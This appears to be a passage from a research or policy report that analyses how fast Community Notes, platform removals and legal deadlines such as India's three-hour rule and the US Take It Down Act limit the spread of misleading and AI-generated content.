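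The slower first note on AI videos probably makes little difference. On the logarithmic curve with an 80-minute half-life, waiting 11.3 hours instead of 9.1 lowers the remaining share from about 17% to 13%. But among posts that had a note, raters reached a verdict on at least one note for 36% of those with AI videos, compared with 30% of those with miscaptioned videos. This higher rate roughly cancels the extra delay. Both remaining shares overestimate what a note could affect, because raters still had to approve the note, and some of their verdicts went against it.

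Images on Reddit can circulate for much longer. Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025), in *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, grouped 5,660 posts from five communities into 1,804 cascades, mostly by matching identical images. Cascades that software had labelled both misleading and AI-generated lasted an average of 577 days and averaged 27 posts, compared with five posts for those that were only AI-generated and fewer than three for those that were only misleading. Among single posts, however, misleading posts without AI images scored highest.

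The Reddit result should be treated with caution, because the classifier for misleading titles agreed with human reviewers only about 80% of the time, and a larger cascade gives the software more posts to flag. The chains may also have been shallower than they look, because Chauhan and colleagues linked each repost to the one just before it in time whenever Reddit gave no explicit source. The long lifespans are more informative, because they mean that a platform that labels one copy of an image may have to deal with the same image again a year later.

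### What data from flagged posts leave out

Both studies of X include only posts that somebody noticed. A post enters CONVEX when a volunteer writes a note about it, and it enters the sample of Drolsbach and colleagues only if raters also find the note helpful. This selection can create an apparent difference in popularity where none exists.

Suppose AI fakes and miscaptioned clips have the same range of audiences, but a fake needs 20,000 views before someone recognises it and a miscaptioned clip needs only 10,000. The AI posts in the data will then have larger audiences on average, because fakes with fewer than 20,000 views never receive a note and so are left out. AI posts do receive their first notes later, which is consistent with this bias but doesn't prove it. The bias could also run the other way. If volunteers easily spot crude AI images, the data will include many that few people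 saw and none of the convincing ones that fooled everybody.

Chrysidis and colleagues had to leave out posts that were no longer accessible, and these may include some of the most harmful. They also found that about 40% of the notes on AI-generated images didn't mention AI explicitly. Drolsbach and colleagues identified AI content from the text of notes, so some AI posts probably ended up in their comparison group, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

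A random sample of all posts would avoid the selection problem, but researchers would need a reliable way to recognise the AI content in it, and the detectors that Chrysidis and colleagues tried were less accurate on newer images. For now, AI posts are known to be more viral only among posts with notes on X, though it is a plausible guess that the same is true of other posts.

### Who sees false content, and what they believe

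*An Information Diffusion Approach to Rumor Propagation and Identification on Twitter* (2020) cites a finding by Grinberg and colleagues that seven sources supplied more than half of all exposures to fake news on Twitter during the 2016 US election. Twitter could have cut exposure sharply by limiting those sources' reach in advance, without having to judge each new story before it spread.

Restrictions on repeat offenders may reach a smaller share of AI-generated posts than of other misleading posts. In the sample of Drolsbach and colleagues, users who posted AI-generated content averaged 1.4 such posts each, while users who posted other misleading content averaged 2.4. However, users may also have posted AI content that never received a note.

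Tokita and colleagues estimated that the 37 false articles in their sample produced 16.5 million potential exposures, 5.8 million of them to people likely to believe the article. These likely believers tended to be politically extreme, unlike most of the people exposed. Likely believers also saw the articles earlier, making up 42.8% of those newly exposed in the first hour and 37.7% by the 24th hour.

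If harm is proportional to belief, a view in the first hour does about 14% more harm than a view a day later, so a late intervention prevents a slightly smaller share of the harm than of the views. This estimate assumes that political ideology alone determines whether someone believes an article.

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, combined experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to estimate the effects of 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines. Misleading content that encouraged scepticism about vaccines, but that fact-checkers never flagged, had 46 times the total estimated impact of flagged falsehoods (Penn Engineering, *Reexamining Misinformation*). The unflagged links were less persuasive than the flagged ones, but far more people saw them (MIT Sloan, 2024).

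In the harm formula, the falsehoods had a higher d and the unflagged links had a much higher N. The falsehoods caused about 2% of the combined damage, so removing them all at the moment of posting would have prevented no more than that. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to fact-checkers, because some of the falsehoods might have reached more people if fact-checkers hadn't flagged them. It also covers the first vaccine rollout in 2021, before AI-generated content was common.

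Faster detection would have done little about the unflagged links, many of which led to mainstream news. Some led to accurate reports that a healthy young person had died shortly after vaccination. Such deaths are rare, and the reports could lead readers to overestimate the risk, but a fact-checker would have had to rate them true.

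## Field studies of fact-checks attached to posts

X publishes the ratings and status history of every Community Note, so researchers can tell to the minute when a correction became visible under a post. They can estimate the correction's effect by comparing the post's spread before and after that minute with the spread of similar posts. Most of the field evidence therefore comes from X, although Meta has adopted X's algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

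### How a note gets published

A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note, usually with a link to a source. Before ordinary users can see the note, other contributors rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the system records as 1, 0.5 or 0. X then uses a "bridging" algorithm to look for notes that people with opposing views find helpful, because a simple majority vote would let a large group on one political side publish any note it liked.

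Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the core of this algorithm. It predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

Here μ is a baseline for the whole platform and i_u is the rater's general generosity. The terms f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale that the algorithm infers from past ratings, which in practice runs mostly from left to right politically. When left-leaning raters praise a left-leaning note, the product f_u·f_n accounts for much of that praise. The term i_n is the note's helpfulness after generosity and political agreement are set aside. X generally shows the note if i_n is at least 0.40, f_n lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks.

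The algorithm also pulls i_n towards zero when there are few ratings. By Laprevotte's calculation, this is equivalent to giving every note about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. If the real ratings exceed what the other terms predict by r on average, then after k ratings

i_n = r·k/(k + 9)

A note with an r of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, while a slightly less convincing one with an r of 0.5 needs 36. Requiring this many ratings makes it harder for a few friends to get a note shown, but it also delays good notes. The algorithm recalculates the scores every hour and holds a successful note for a short time before showing it. The note's status can still change until two weeks after it was created.

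Only about one proposed note in ten is shown. Most of the rest stay in the category "Needs More Ratings". The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) explains that some of these notes have hardly any ratings, while others have dozens but draw support from only one political side. More raters would help the first group but not necessarily the second.

### The effect of a note on a post's spread

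Slaughter and colleagues collected engagement data on 40,078 posts for which contributors had proposed notes, and X attached a note to 6,757 of them. The estimates cover March to June 2023. The team used synthetic controls to estimate how a noted post would have fared without its note. They combined posts without a visible note into a weighted average that matched the noted post's engagement until the note appeared. The estimated effect of the note is the difference in engagement after that point.

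Once a note was attached, reposts fell by 46.1% and likes by 44.1%, but views by only 13.5%. Over a post's whole life, reposts fell by only 11.6% and views by 5.5%, because much of the spread happened before the note was attached.

Views probably fell less than reposts because, even without new reposts, the author's followers still come across a post and the feed can still recommend it. *Collaboratively Adding Context to Social Media Posts* (Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément, 2024) points out that X did not automatically reduce the visibility of a post with a note, so any drop in its spread came from people's reactions to the note.

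The effect on total reposts depended strongly on how long it took to attach the fact-check. For posts with the same delay, dividing the cut in total reposts by the cut in reposts after attachment gives an estimate of the remaining share. The last two columns of the table show the share that exponential decay would predict at the middle of each delay range, or at 47 hours for the last row.

| Delay from post to note | Cut in total reposts | Estimated remaining share | Predicted, 80-minute half-life | Predicted, 6.25-hour half-life |
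|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 24.9% | about 50% | 3% | 49% |
| 12–23 hours | 12.3% | about 28% | 0.01% | 14% |
| 23–47 hours | 4.3% | about 11% | under 0.001% | 2% |
| Over 47 hours | 0.1% | about 2% | under 0.001% | under 1% |

The 80-minute half-life of a typical tweet is far too short for posts with notes, which are far more popular and last longer. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) found in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* that posts with visible notes took an average of 6.25 hours to get half of the reposts they received in the first 36 hours. That half-life is enough to explain the first row of the table. In the later rows, the real share is still higher than predicted, as expected if reposts have a long tail.

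Selection probably adds to the difference. A note needs ratings to become visible, and contributors are more likely to rate a note on a post that people are still looking at. A post that stops spreading within an hour may therefore never get a visible note. The remaining shares in the table apply only to posts that received notes, and a false post picked at random would probably have less of its spread left after the same delay.

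By the same division, about 25% of reposts and 41% of views across all noted posts were still to come when the average note appeared.

### Why other studies found larger effects, or none

Chuai and colleagues used a different method on a larger sample, 237,677 posts from October 2022 to June 2024. They matched each post that had a visible note with a similar post that had none, then compared how the two changed around the time the note appeared (difference-in-differences). Notes reduced later reposts by 62.0%. In the published version, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) put the reduction at 61.2% and found it was weaker for posts from influential accounts.

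The gap between this estimate and Slaughter and colleagues' 46.1% partly reflects timing, because the effect grew as the programme aged, from about 25% in the first month to 70.5% after 21 months. For March to June 2023, the months that Slaughter and colleagues studied, monthly estimates using Chuai and colleagues' method ranged from 45.6% to 55.2%.

The reduction in reposts also grew in the hours after a note appeared, from 38.6% in the first hour to 54.8% in the second and 68.2% in the twelfth. A branching process would produce this pattern. At first, the note only discourages people who are looking at the post from reposting it. Later, the post also reaches fewer people because of those missing reposts, so there are fewer people to repost it.

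That may partly explain why X's staff measured a smaller effect in an internal randomised test in 2021, in which notes reduced retweets by 25% to 34%, according to Renault and colleagues. If the test mainly measured whether people who saw a note reposted less, it would have missed the reposts lost further down the cascade. The programme was also new, and Chuai and colleagues found weak effects in its early months too.

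Because noted posts may differ from others, Renault and colleagues compared 575 tweets whose notes narrowly passed the publication threshold with 711 whose notes narrowly missed it. These groups should be much alike apart from the visible note. Retweets fell by 49.1% after publication. A separate comparison, which paired tweets by their retweet counts before the note, gave a 52.4% drop.

Notes reduced retweets over the whole life of the tweets by about 16%. The average note appeared after 15.5 hours, when a typical tweet already had nearly 80% of its retweets, so halving the rest should have prevented only about 10% of the total. The actual reduction was larger because the most visible tweets got their notes sooner. Estimates based on the average delay across posts therefore understate the benefit if notes reach widely seen posts first.

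Notes can also lead authors to delete their posts. Renault and colleagues found that 15.8% of tweets with notes just above the threshold were later deleted, compared with 8.6% of those just below it. Chuai and colleagues found a similar gap, of 17.3% against 9.8%. The University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* describes a study in which public notes made deletion 32% more likely than notes that only contributors could see. A deleted post gets no further views, so estimates based only on surviving posts probably understate the effect of notes. However, *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no clear change in what corrected users posted later.

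One study seems to contradict the rest. Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, looked at tweets from July 2021 to April 2023, a period in which notes became visible to all users in the United States and then to the rest of the world. They found no evidence that either step reduced retweets or likes of misleading tweets.

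A small effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Suppose that each note cut later reposts by 25%, as in the programme's first month, and that 25% of a post's reposts would normally come after the note appeared. A noted post would then lose about 6% of its total reposts. If 17% of misleading posts had notes, as in Slaughter and colleagues' sample, the average misleading post would lose about 1%. Reposts vary so much between posts that a change this small is very hard to detect.

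The kind of tweet that contributors checked also changed over the same period. Engagement with fact-checked tweets fell after the worldwide launch, but it fell for true and false tweets alike, and the decline disappeared when the team looked only at authors who had been checked both before and after. The roll-out study measures the whole programme's effect on misleading content, while the others measure a note's effect on the post it is attached to. Notes can therefore work well on the posts that get them even if the programme has little effect on misleading content overall.

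### Speed compared with coverage

Slaughter and colleagues' results for views imply a coverage of 17%, an effect of 13.5% and a remaining share of 41%. Multiplying these together, as in the harm formula, gives a 0.9% reduction in views across all the posts for which someone had proposed a note.

If every existing note had appeared at the moment of posting, the remaining share would have been 100% and the reduction would have been 2.3%, about 2.4 times the actual reduction. If every post had received a note, with the same delays as now, the reduction would have been 5.5%, about 5.9 times the actual reduction. With both changes, it would have been 13.5%.

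Adding notes within half a day is a realistic goal, though adding them instantly is not. If all notes worked as well as those that appeared after 1 to 12 hours, the average reduction in reposts of a noted post would rise from 11.6% to 24.9%. At its present speed, X could get the same total benefit by raising coverage from 17% to about 36%.

These multiples depend on several assumptions, some of which favour coverage too much. The calculation treats posts with and without notes as equally popular. In Chuai and colleagues' data, the median post with a visible note had 432 reposts and the median post without one had 258. If views differed in the same proportion, the noted posts would have about a quarter of all views, and full coverage would multiply the benefit by 3.9 instead of 5.9.

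Also, not every post with a proposed note deserves one. If a third of them were not misleading, correct notes on all the others would multiply the benefit by about 2.8, after allowing for popularity as well. That is only a little more than the 2.4 from removing all delay. But the sample leaves out misleading posts for which nobody proposed a note. Including them would lower the figure for present coverage and leave more room for improvement.

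The calculation also leaves out that early notes seem to work better than late ones. Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced later reposts by 68.0% when they appeared 4 to 8 hours after the post, but by 46.1% when they appeared after 20 to 24 hours. Removing the delay would therefore probably multiply the benefit by more than 2.4.

Counting only views leaves out the most obvious purpose of a note, which is to inform the people who read it. Someone who sees a false post with its note has still viewed the post but may be less misled. If the note removed 30% of the harm from each such view, it would reduce later harm by about 39% instead of 13.5%, and total harm by 2.75% instead of 0.9%. The multiples for speed and coverage would stay the same.

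These figures would change if notes also reached people who had seen the post earlier. If the note repaired 5% of the harm to those viewers, removing the delay would multiply the benefit by about 2.1, because a late note would already provide some of the benefit. The multiple for full coverage would stay the same. Under most of these assumptions, expanding coverage could therefore add more benefit than cutting the delay, though a large cut in the delay could add nearly as much.

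### Whether AI writers remove the delay

X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. X and outside developers can now run programs that research posts and propose notes, but human contributors still decide which notes appear. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), the team that runs the programme, report that the number of helpful notes per day had risen by 86% a year later. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote half of all visible notes, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception.

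Much of this growth came from covering more posts. In June 2026, 42% of the posts with a helpful note had only AI-written notes. If people would not have written notes on those posts, AI raised the number of posts with a helpful note by about 72%. This estimate may be somewhat high, because contributors who see a good AI note have less reason to write their own.

The gain in speed is less clear. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, analysed 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, 7.4% of them written by AI. The median time from creation to first verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The mean was higher, at 21 to 22 hours for both, because a tenth of the notes took about 45 hours or more.

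These times start when the note is written, so they leave out any time AI might save by writing notes sooner. But in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and found that, on posts with both human and AI notes, 66% of the human notes came first. People can write a note whenever they notice a misleading post, whereas X gave posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them.

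The late start put the AI notes at a disadvantage. Raters near the political centre scored them about 0.1 higher than the human notes on a scale from 0 to 1, but the AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, and 13% of them became visible, compared with 18%. The AI writer had little or no advantage in ratings on posts about AI-generated content, though it did well on subjects such as health, where authoritative sources are easier to find.

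X's own AI writer is faster. In June 2026, it wrote the first lasting note on 60% of the posts that also had a note from someone else. Unlike a new writer, it has access to all four of X's feeds of suspicious posts. A post can enter the largest feed on a weak signal, such as a user asking X's chatbot whether the post is true. A post enters the smallest feed only if several users explicitly request a note.

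These signals take time to build up. The median post was 3.1 hours old when it entered the largest feed and 10.1 hours old when it entered the smallest. A tenth of posts reached the largest feed within nine minutes, so very early notes are possible. However, about two thirds of the posts on which X's writer submitted a note came through the two middle feeds, where the median age was between 8.8 and 10 hours.

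A rough calculation suggests that writing notes faster would now achieve little. Suppose a post waits nine hours for flags and its note waits six hours for ratings, while the writing itself takes no time. If the post's spread decays exponentially with a half-life of 6.25 hours, 19% of it is still to come when the note appears. Without the wait for flags, that share would be 51%, and without the wait for ratings, it would be 37%. Medians from different datasets don't add up exactly, but both long waits are for people to act.

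The wait for ratings is harder to remove than the wait for a note to be written. X could show AI writers more posts earlier, though this would take more computation and produce more unnecessary notes. But every note still needs raters, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and most notes never get enough. A note effectively needs about ten ratings to become visible, and Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer.

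Waiting longer rarely helps an undecided note. Laprevotte looked at undecided notes that had failed only because their helpfulness score was too low. Of those at least six months old, 44% had received no ratings from established contributors after the first day, and 69% had received none after the third. Contributors seem to lose interest in a note as interest in the post fades. A shortage of ratings therefore prevents some notes from being shown and delays others.

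The R Street Institute estimated how many AI notes stayed hidden because of this shortage. It counted 7,040 that had too few ratings but that the algorithm had not blocked for one-sided support. If raters had judged them as favourably as other notes by the same writers, about 6,200 would have become visible, more than doubling the number of helpful AI notes in the period. The estimate is probably too high, since notes that get few ratings may be less useful than those that get more.

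More text can worsen the shortage of raters, because notes compete for the same ones. In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which an AI drafts and then revises in response to contributors' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 versions of these notes up to May. The revisions improved the notes, but only 1.8% became visible, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones. The median collaborative note had five raters, and only 41% of those who rated a first version came back to rate the second.

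Because ratings are scarce, X's writer uses them sparingly. It skips posts that are unlikely to get a helpful note and deletes its own notes when the first few ratings are poor. In June 2026, it produced 52% of helpful notes while using 22% of the ratings.

Publishing AI notes without human ratings would remove the longest unavoidable wait, but also the main check on errors. In R Street's data, 11% of the AI notes that reached a verdict were rated unhelpful. Raters' most common complaint was that the note wasn't needed, for instance because it corrected an obvious joke. The notes without a verdict might well have a higher rate of such mistakes.

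Laprevotte proposes a rule for getting more out of existing ratings. X would also publish a note if the evidence for it were at least as strong as the evidence for five notes that X had already published. The comparison uses eight measures, including the support and opposition from each political side, and the note must still pass if it receives one additional strongly negative rating. Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, using the ratings in the order they arrived.

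Notes that both systems published appeared a median of 0.9 hours earlier under the new rule. If X kept its present system and added the rule, it would publish 39.2% more notes. With a half-life of 6.25 hours, a lead of 0.9 hours raises the remaining share by only about a tenth, so the rule would have more effect by increasing coverage than by publishing notes sooner, but only if many of the extra notes are on posts that had none.

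The extra notes were somewhat weaker than those X publishes now. When randomly chosen raters gave a clear verdict, it was favourable 85.8% of the time for the extra notes and 90.8% for X's current ones. The rule would also make it harder for a hostile group to block a note but easier to get one published. In a simulated attack, five established accounts could get 17.7% of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0%.

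### How long corrections take

Published figures for the delay of Community Notes vary widely, mainly because they measure different intervals.

| Source | Interval | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues | Post to visible note | 14.3 hours | 15.5 hours |
| Chuai and colleagues | Post to visible note | 18.1 hours | 61.4 hours |
| Laprevotte, citing earlier work | Post to visible note | not given | 26 hours |
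| R Street Institute, AI notes | Note written to verdict | 6.0 hours | 21–22 hours |
| R Street Institute, human notes | Note written to verdict | 6.3 hours | 21–22 hours |

The six hours in R Street's data leave out the time before anyone wrote the note, so they don't mean that notes have become twice as fast since 2023. Adding the median of 10.4 hours that Wu and colleagues found for that earlier wait on health posts gives roughly 16 hours, close to the medians in the first two rows.

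Means are less stable because a few very late notes can raise them sharply. Chuai and colleagues' mean is more than three times their median. The 14-day figure sometimes cited in discussions of Community Notes is presumably such a mean. If 95 out of 100 notes appeared after 15 hours and the other five after nine months, the mean would be 14 days. X fixes a note's status two weeks after the note is created, so delays of many months must come mostly from notes that people write on old posts.

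Neither kind of average gives the remaining share, so the percentage of notes that appear within, say, six or twelve hours would be more useful, especially if widely viewed posts counted more heavily.

Professional fact-checkers usually take longer than the crowd. The median delay was six days for the tweets about the Russo-Ukrainian conflict in *Too Little, Too Late*, and Laprevotte cites a median of four days for the 2022 US midterm elections. The four-day delay is measured from the first appearance of a false story, so it would have been shorter for a post that repeated the story later.

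Such delays are too long for a fact-check to help with the original post, but it can still help with later posts that make the same claim. AI writers often cite news agencies and fact-checking organisations such as Reuters, Snopes and AFP Fact Check in their notes. An article that took six days can therefore support a note on the next copy of the same video within hours, if someone flags the copy and enough people rate the note.

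## Records of how long platforms take to remove content

Removal stops a post more completely than a note does, but platforms rarely disclose when they remove posts. The main public record is the European Union's database of moderation decisions, where each "statement of reasons" gives the dates of the post and the decision. Truong and colleagues collected about 513,000 statements from 2024 in which five platforms gave illegality as the reason for acting. The table shows each platform's mean delay, estimated by fitting an exponential curve to its delays. The last column applies the random-delay formula with a half-life of 6.25 hours, the average for reposts of posts with visible notes on X.

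| Platform | Statements | Mean delay | Expected remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days | 6% |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | 1.2% |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | 0.4% |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | 0.3% |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | 0.1% |

If the half-life were a full day, the remaining share would rise to 19% for TikTok but only to about 4% for Facebook. The true mean delays are probably longer, because the exponential curve underweights the longest delays.

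These delays are only indirect evidence about AI deception, because they cover illegal content of every kind and many false claims are legal. About 92% of YouTube's statements concerned copyright. The mean delay also varied by type of violation. On YouTube it ranged from 12 days for hate speech to 2,362 days, or about six and a half years, for breaches of privacy. On TikTok it ranged from one day for child endangerment to 54 days for fraud, which is probably the closest of these categories to AI deception.

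A long mean delay doesn't always indicate a slow platform. If someone complains today about a video from 2018 and YouTube removes it within the hour, the database records a delay of several years. A platform that searches its old posts for violations will therefore look slower than one that doesn't.

The platforms also report on themselves. They attribute more than 99% of their decisions to their own terms of service, which they can do without having to assess whether the content is illegal, so the statements about illegal content are a small and possibly unusual sample. Truong and colleagues left out X because its entries showed suspicious patterns, and discarded 2,949 TikTok entries that gave 1 January 2000 as the posting date, before TikTok existed.

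Posts that are never removed have no removal delay, so they don't affect the mean delay. *Too Little, Too Late* follows 500 false tweets about the war in Ukraine. In May 2024, more than a year after most of them appeared, 84% were still online, and X had suspended only 26 of the 428 accounts that posted them. For the tweets that were sanctioned in some way, retweeting had generally levelled off before the sanction.

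### A simulation of faster removal

Truong and colleagues simulated a network of about 10,000 accounts, with follower links taken from Twitter, to estimate what faster removal would achieve. At each step, an account can post something new, reshare a post from its feed or do nothing. Accounts are more likely to reshare posts that are appealing, recent and popular. About 1% of new posts are illegal, and 10% of the accounts produce roughly 90% of them.

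Every illegal post still online has the same chance of removal at each step:

chance of removal = 1 − e^(−1/τ)

Here τ is the mean delay. Removal deletes the post from all feeds at once. For each set of parameters, the team ran the simulation 70 times with removal and 70 times without it, then compared the share of illegal posts in people's feeds, impressions (total views) and reach (the number of different viewers).

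A mean delay below nine hours reduced all three by about 95% to 100%. With a mean of one day, reach and impressions fell by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal made no significant difference to the share of illegal posts in feeds. By this estimate, the removals on Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube did almost nothing to limit the spread of illegal content.

The benefits at short delays look too large. For a mean delay of nine hours, the random-delay formula gives an expected remaining share of 18% with the 80-minute half-life of a typical tweet and 50% with a half-life of 6.25 hours. For a mean delay of one day, the same half-lives give 7% and 27%. Posts would need a half-life of about 25 hours to reach 60% at a mean delay of one day.

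The length of the simulation's steps probably explains much of the gap. Truong and colleagues express τ in days and base the accounts' activity on posts per day, so each step apparently represents one day. The removal formula deletes 63% of illegal posts in a single step when the mean delay is one day, and 93% when it is nine hours. These percentages are close to the reported reductions of 60% and 95%, so most of the benefit may have come from deleting posts before they could spread. On X, a typical post gets most of its views within the first day, which a simulation with one-day steps can't represent in detail.

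Other assumptions may make removal look more effective than it is. The simulation leaves out re-uploads of deleted posts. It also leaves out recommendations from outside a user's network, which could spread a new post faster. Finally, it treats all illegal posts as equally easy to detect. If a platform catches crude fakes within minutes and convincing ones after a month, its average delay will understate how long the convincing ones stay up.

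The result for long delays could be too pessimistic for some platforms. The simulated network resembles Twitter, where old posts quickly disappear from view. On YouTube, people can find a video through search months after it was posted, so removing it late may still prevent some views.

### Engagement before removal on Facebook

*Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* uses daily snapshots of Facebook posts by 2,551 US news publishers and commentators to find out which posts disappeared and roughly when. It then uses other posts from the same page to predict how much engagement (likes, shares and comments) each missing post would have received. In the baseline period, removed posts last appeared in the data a mean of 23.7 hours after publication, close to the one-day mean in the simulation. But removal prevented only 21% of the predicted engagement, compared with 60% in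 the simulation.

The daily snapshots could distort this figure in either direction. A post that Facebook deleted within a few hours might never have entered the data, so the fastest and most useful removals may be missing. A post could also have stayed up for another 24 hours after its last snapshot, in which case removing it prevented less than estimated. Some authors may also have deleted their own posts.

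Popular posts stayed up longer. Only 61 of the 3,843 removed posts were viral, but they stayed up for 31 hours on average and received 45% of all engagement with removed posts. Around the time Facebook typically removed them, viral posts were each still gaining about 1,583 reactions, shares and comments an hour, compared with 7.5 for other posts. Removing the 61 viral posts an hour earlier would therefore have prevented roughly 97,000 engagements, while removing all the others an hour earlier would have prevented about 28,000. A platform with few reviewers can reduce exposure more by checking fast-growing posts first than by slightly shortening the delay for every post.

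In *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025) followed 2.6 million posts in English, Ukrainian and Russian during the summer of 2023. They found a similar benefit from removal in this later period, with removal preventing 24% to 30% of predicted engagement. They checked the posts every two or six hours, depending on the language, which gave them a better chance of catching quick removals.

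Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025) reports that the median post took three hours to get half of its engagement, but only 83.5% of engagement came within 48 hours. With a half-life of three hours and a mean delay of 23.7 hours, the random-delay formula predicts that, on average, 15% of a post's engagement is still to come when it is removed. The measured benefits of removal are somewhat larger, as expected given the long tail of engagement.

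Most of the removed posts were some form of spam, so the percentages may not hold for political fakes or cloned voices. But Edelson's explanation applies more widely. She blames the "mismatch" between slow moderation and a fast feed, and argues that neither is necessarily a problem by itself. Facebook could correct the mismatch by moderating faster or by recommending new posts more slowly.

### The delay before a report

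Most of the delay in the European records probably comes before a platform knows about the post. Truong and colleagues point out that in the platforms' own transparency reports for 2024, the median time from notice to action was generally under 24 hours. In reports for 2022 under German and Austrian law, platforms removed 80% of illegal content within 24 hours.

If removal delays on Facebook are exponentially distributed, their mean of 31 days corresponds to a median of about 21 days. If one of those 21 days comes after the notice, cutting that day to three hours would shorten the total by about 4%. The comparison is rough because the transparency reports don't list illegal content separately. The EU database doesn't record when a platform detected a post or received a report about it, so nobody outside the platforms can measure the delays before and after that point for the same posts. Truong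 and colleagues want the EU to require that date, along with some measure of how many people the post reached.

Platforms don't always act quickly on reports. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented women on X. They then used the platform's forms to report half as copyright violations, which US law requires platforms to deal with promptly, and half as non-consensual nudity, which no US law at the time required platforms to remove. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, taking 20.3 hours on average. It removed none of the others in the three weeks that followed.

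The legal duty is the most likely reason for such a large difference, though the forms also differed. The copyright form required a legal statement and a link to the original picture, while the nudity form required official identification. The images averaged only eight views each, so X may have given them low priority.

In the experiment, the team waited at least ten days before reporting any image, partly to give X time to find the images itself. All 50 were still online when the team reported them. In an earlier test, reporting one copy of an image did not lead X to remove another copy, even from the same account. A victim might therefore have to find and report each copy.

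### Legal deadlines

Legal deadlines usually start when a platform receives a notice or an order, so they can't shorten the time content stays up before then. Germany's Network Enforcement Act gave platforms 24 hours to remove "obviously illegal" content and seven days for other illegal content. Austria had a similar law. The EU's Digital Services Act replaced these fixed limits with a duty to act "expeditiously", which leaves more time for difficult cases but makes it harder to tell when a platform is late.

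In the United States, the Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images shared without consent, along with known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) has enforced the Act since 19 May 2026. The Act covers AI-generated images as well as real ones, but not deceptive content in general, so it would not apply to the fake video of the mayor.

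India has the shortest deadlines. Since 20 February 2026, platforms have had three hours to remove unlawful content after a court order or government notice, according to News On AIR's *Govt sets 3-Hour deadline for social media platforms* (2026). The previous limit was 36 hours. *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*, a summary of the changes by the law firm Freshfields, also describes a two-hour limit for intimate or impersonating content, and limits of 36 hours and seven days for other complaints. The amendments also require labels on AI-generated content. In August, the responsible ministry restated the three-hour rule, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt reduces 'unlawful' content removal deadline for social media firms* (2026).

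The table shows how much of a post's spread would still be to come if a platform acted exactly at the deadline, assuming exponential decay with a half-life of 6.25 hours.

| Deadline after notice | Remaining share, notice after 1 hour | Remaining share, notice after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours (India, intimate or impersonating content) | 72% | 6% |
| 3 hours (India, court order or government notice) | 64% | 5% |
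| 24 hours (Germany's former rule) | 6% | 0.5% |
| 48 hours (US, intimate images) | 0.4% | 0.03% |

A short deadline helps only if the platform is notified early. India's three-hour limit can achieve little if a court or an official takes a day to act, and a report from an ordinary viewer does not start the three hours.

For intimate images, the last row understates the value of removal. Qiwei and colleagues note that such images often stay online for years, and that a single view by an employer or relative can do serious damage. Removal after 48 hours can spare the victim years of further exposure, even if the initial surge in views is over.

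Public evidence on compliance is thin. Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms around the May deadline and found some way to report AI-generated intimate images on all but Apple's, though some of the forms were hard to find or required an account (*Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*). According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen unnamed companies on 20 May over apparent violations, but did not formally find that they had broken the law. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how victims could complain about a platform that missed the 48-hour limit.

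None of this shows how often platforms meet the limit or how long they take. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, published on the day enforcement began, called on companies to include requests under the Act in their transparency reports. Such data would be more useful if it measured the time to removal from publication as well as from the request.

### Wrongful removals

A platform can meet almost any deadline by removing whatever people report. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the Take It Down Act encourages this because a platform risks large fines for leaving an image up but has immunity if it removes a lawful one in good faith. She worries that people will use the law against sex workers who consented to publication, against trans people and against political speech.

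France's Constitutional Council accepted a similar objection in 2020, when it struck down a law with short removal deadlines. According to Truong and colleagues, the Council reasoned that content is often not obviously unlawful and that the deadline left platforms no time to wait for a judge's decision.

Wrongful removals caused by deadlines are harder to count. Truong and colleagues cite a study of comments on Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden in the summer of 2023. In that study, between 87.5% and 99.7% of the comments that disappeared were legal. The share was highest in Germany, which still had its 24-hour rule. But these figures are a poor measure of the errors that deadlines cause, because some users will have deleted their own comments and a platform may legitimately remove a legal comment that breaks its rules.

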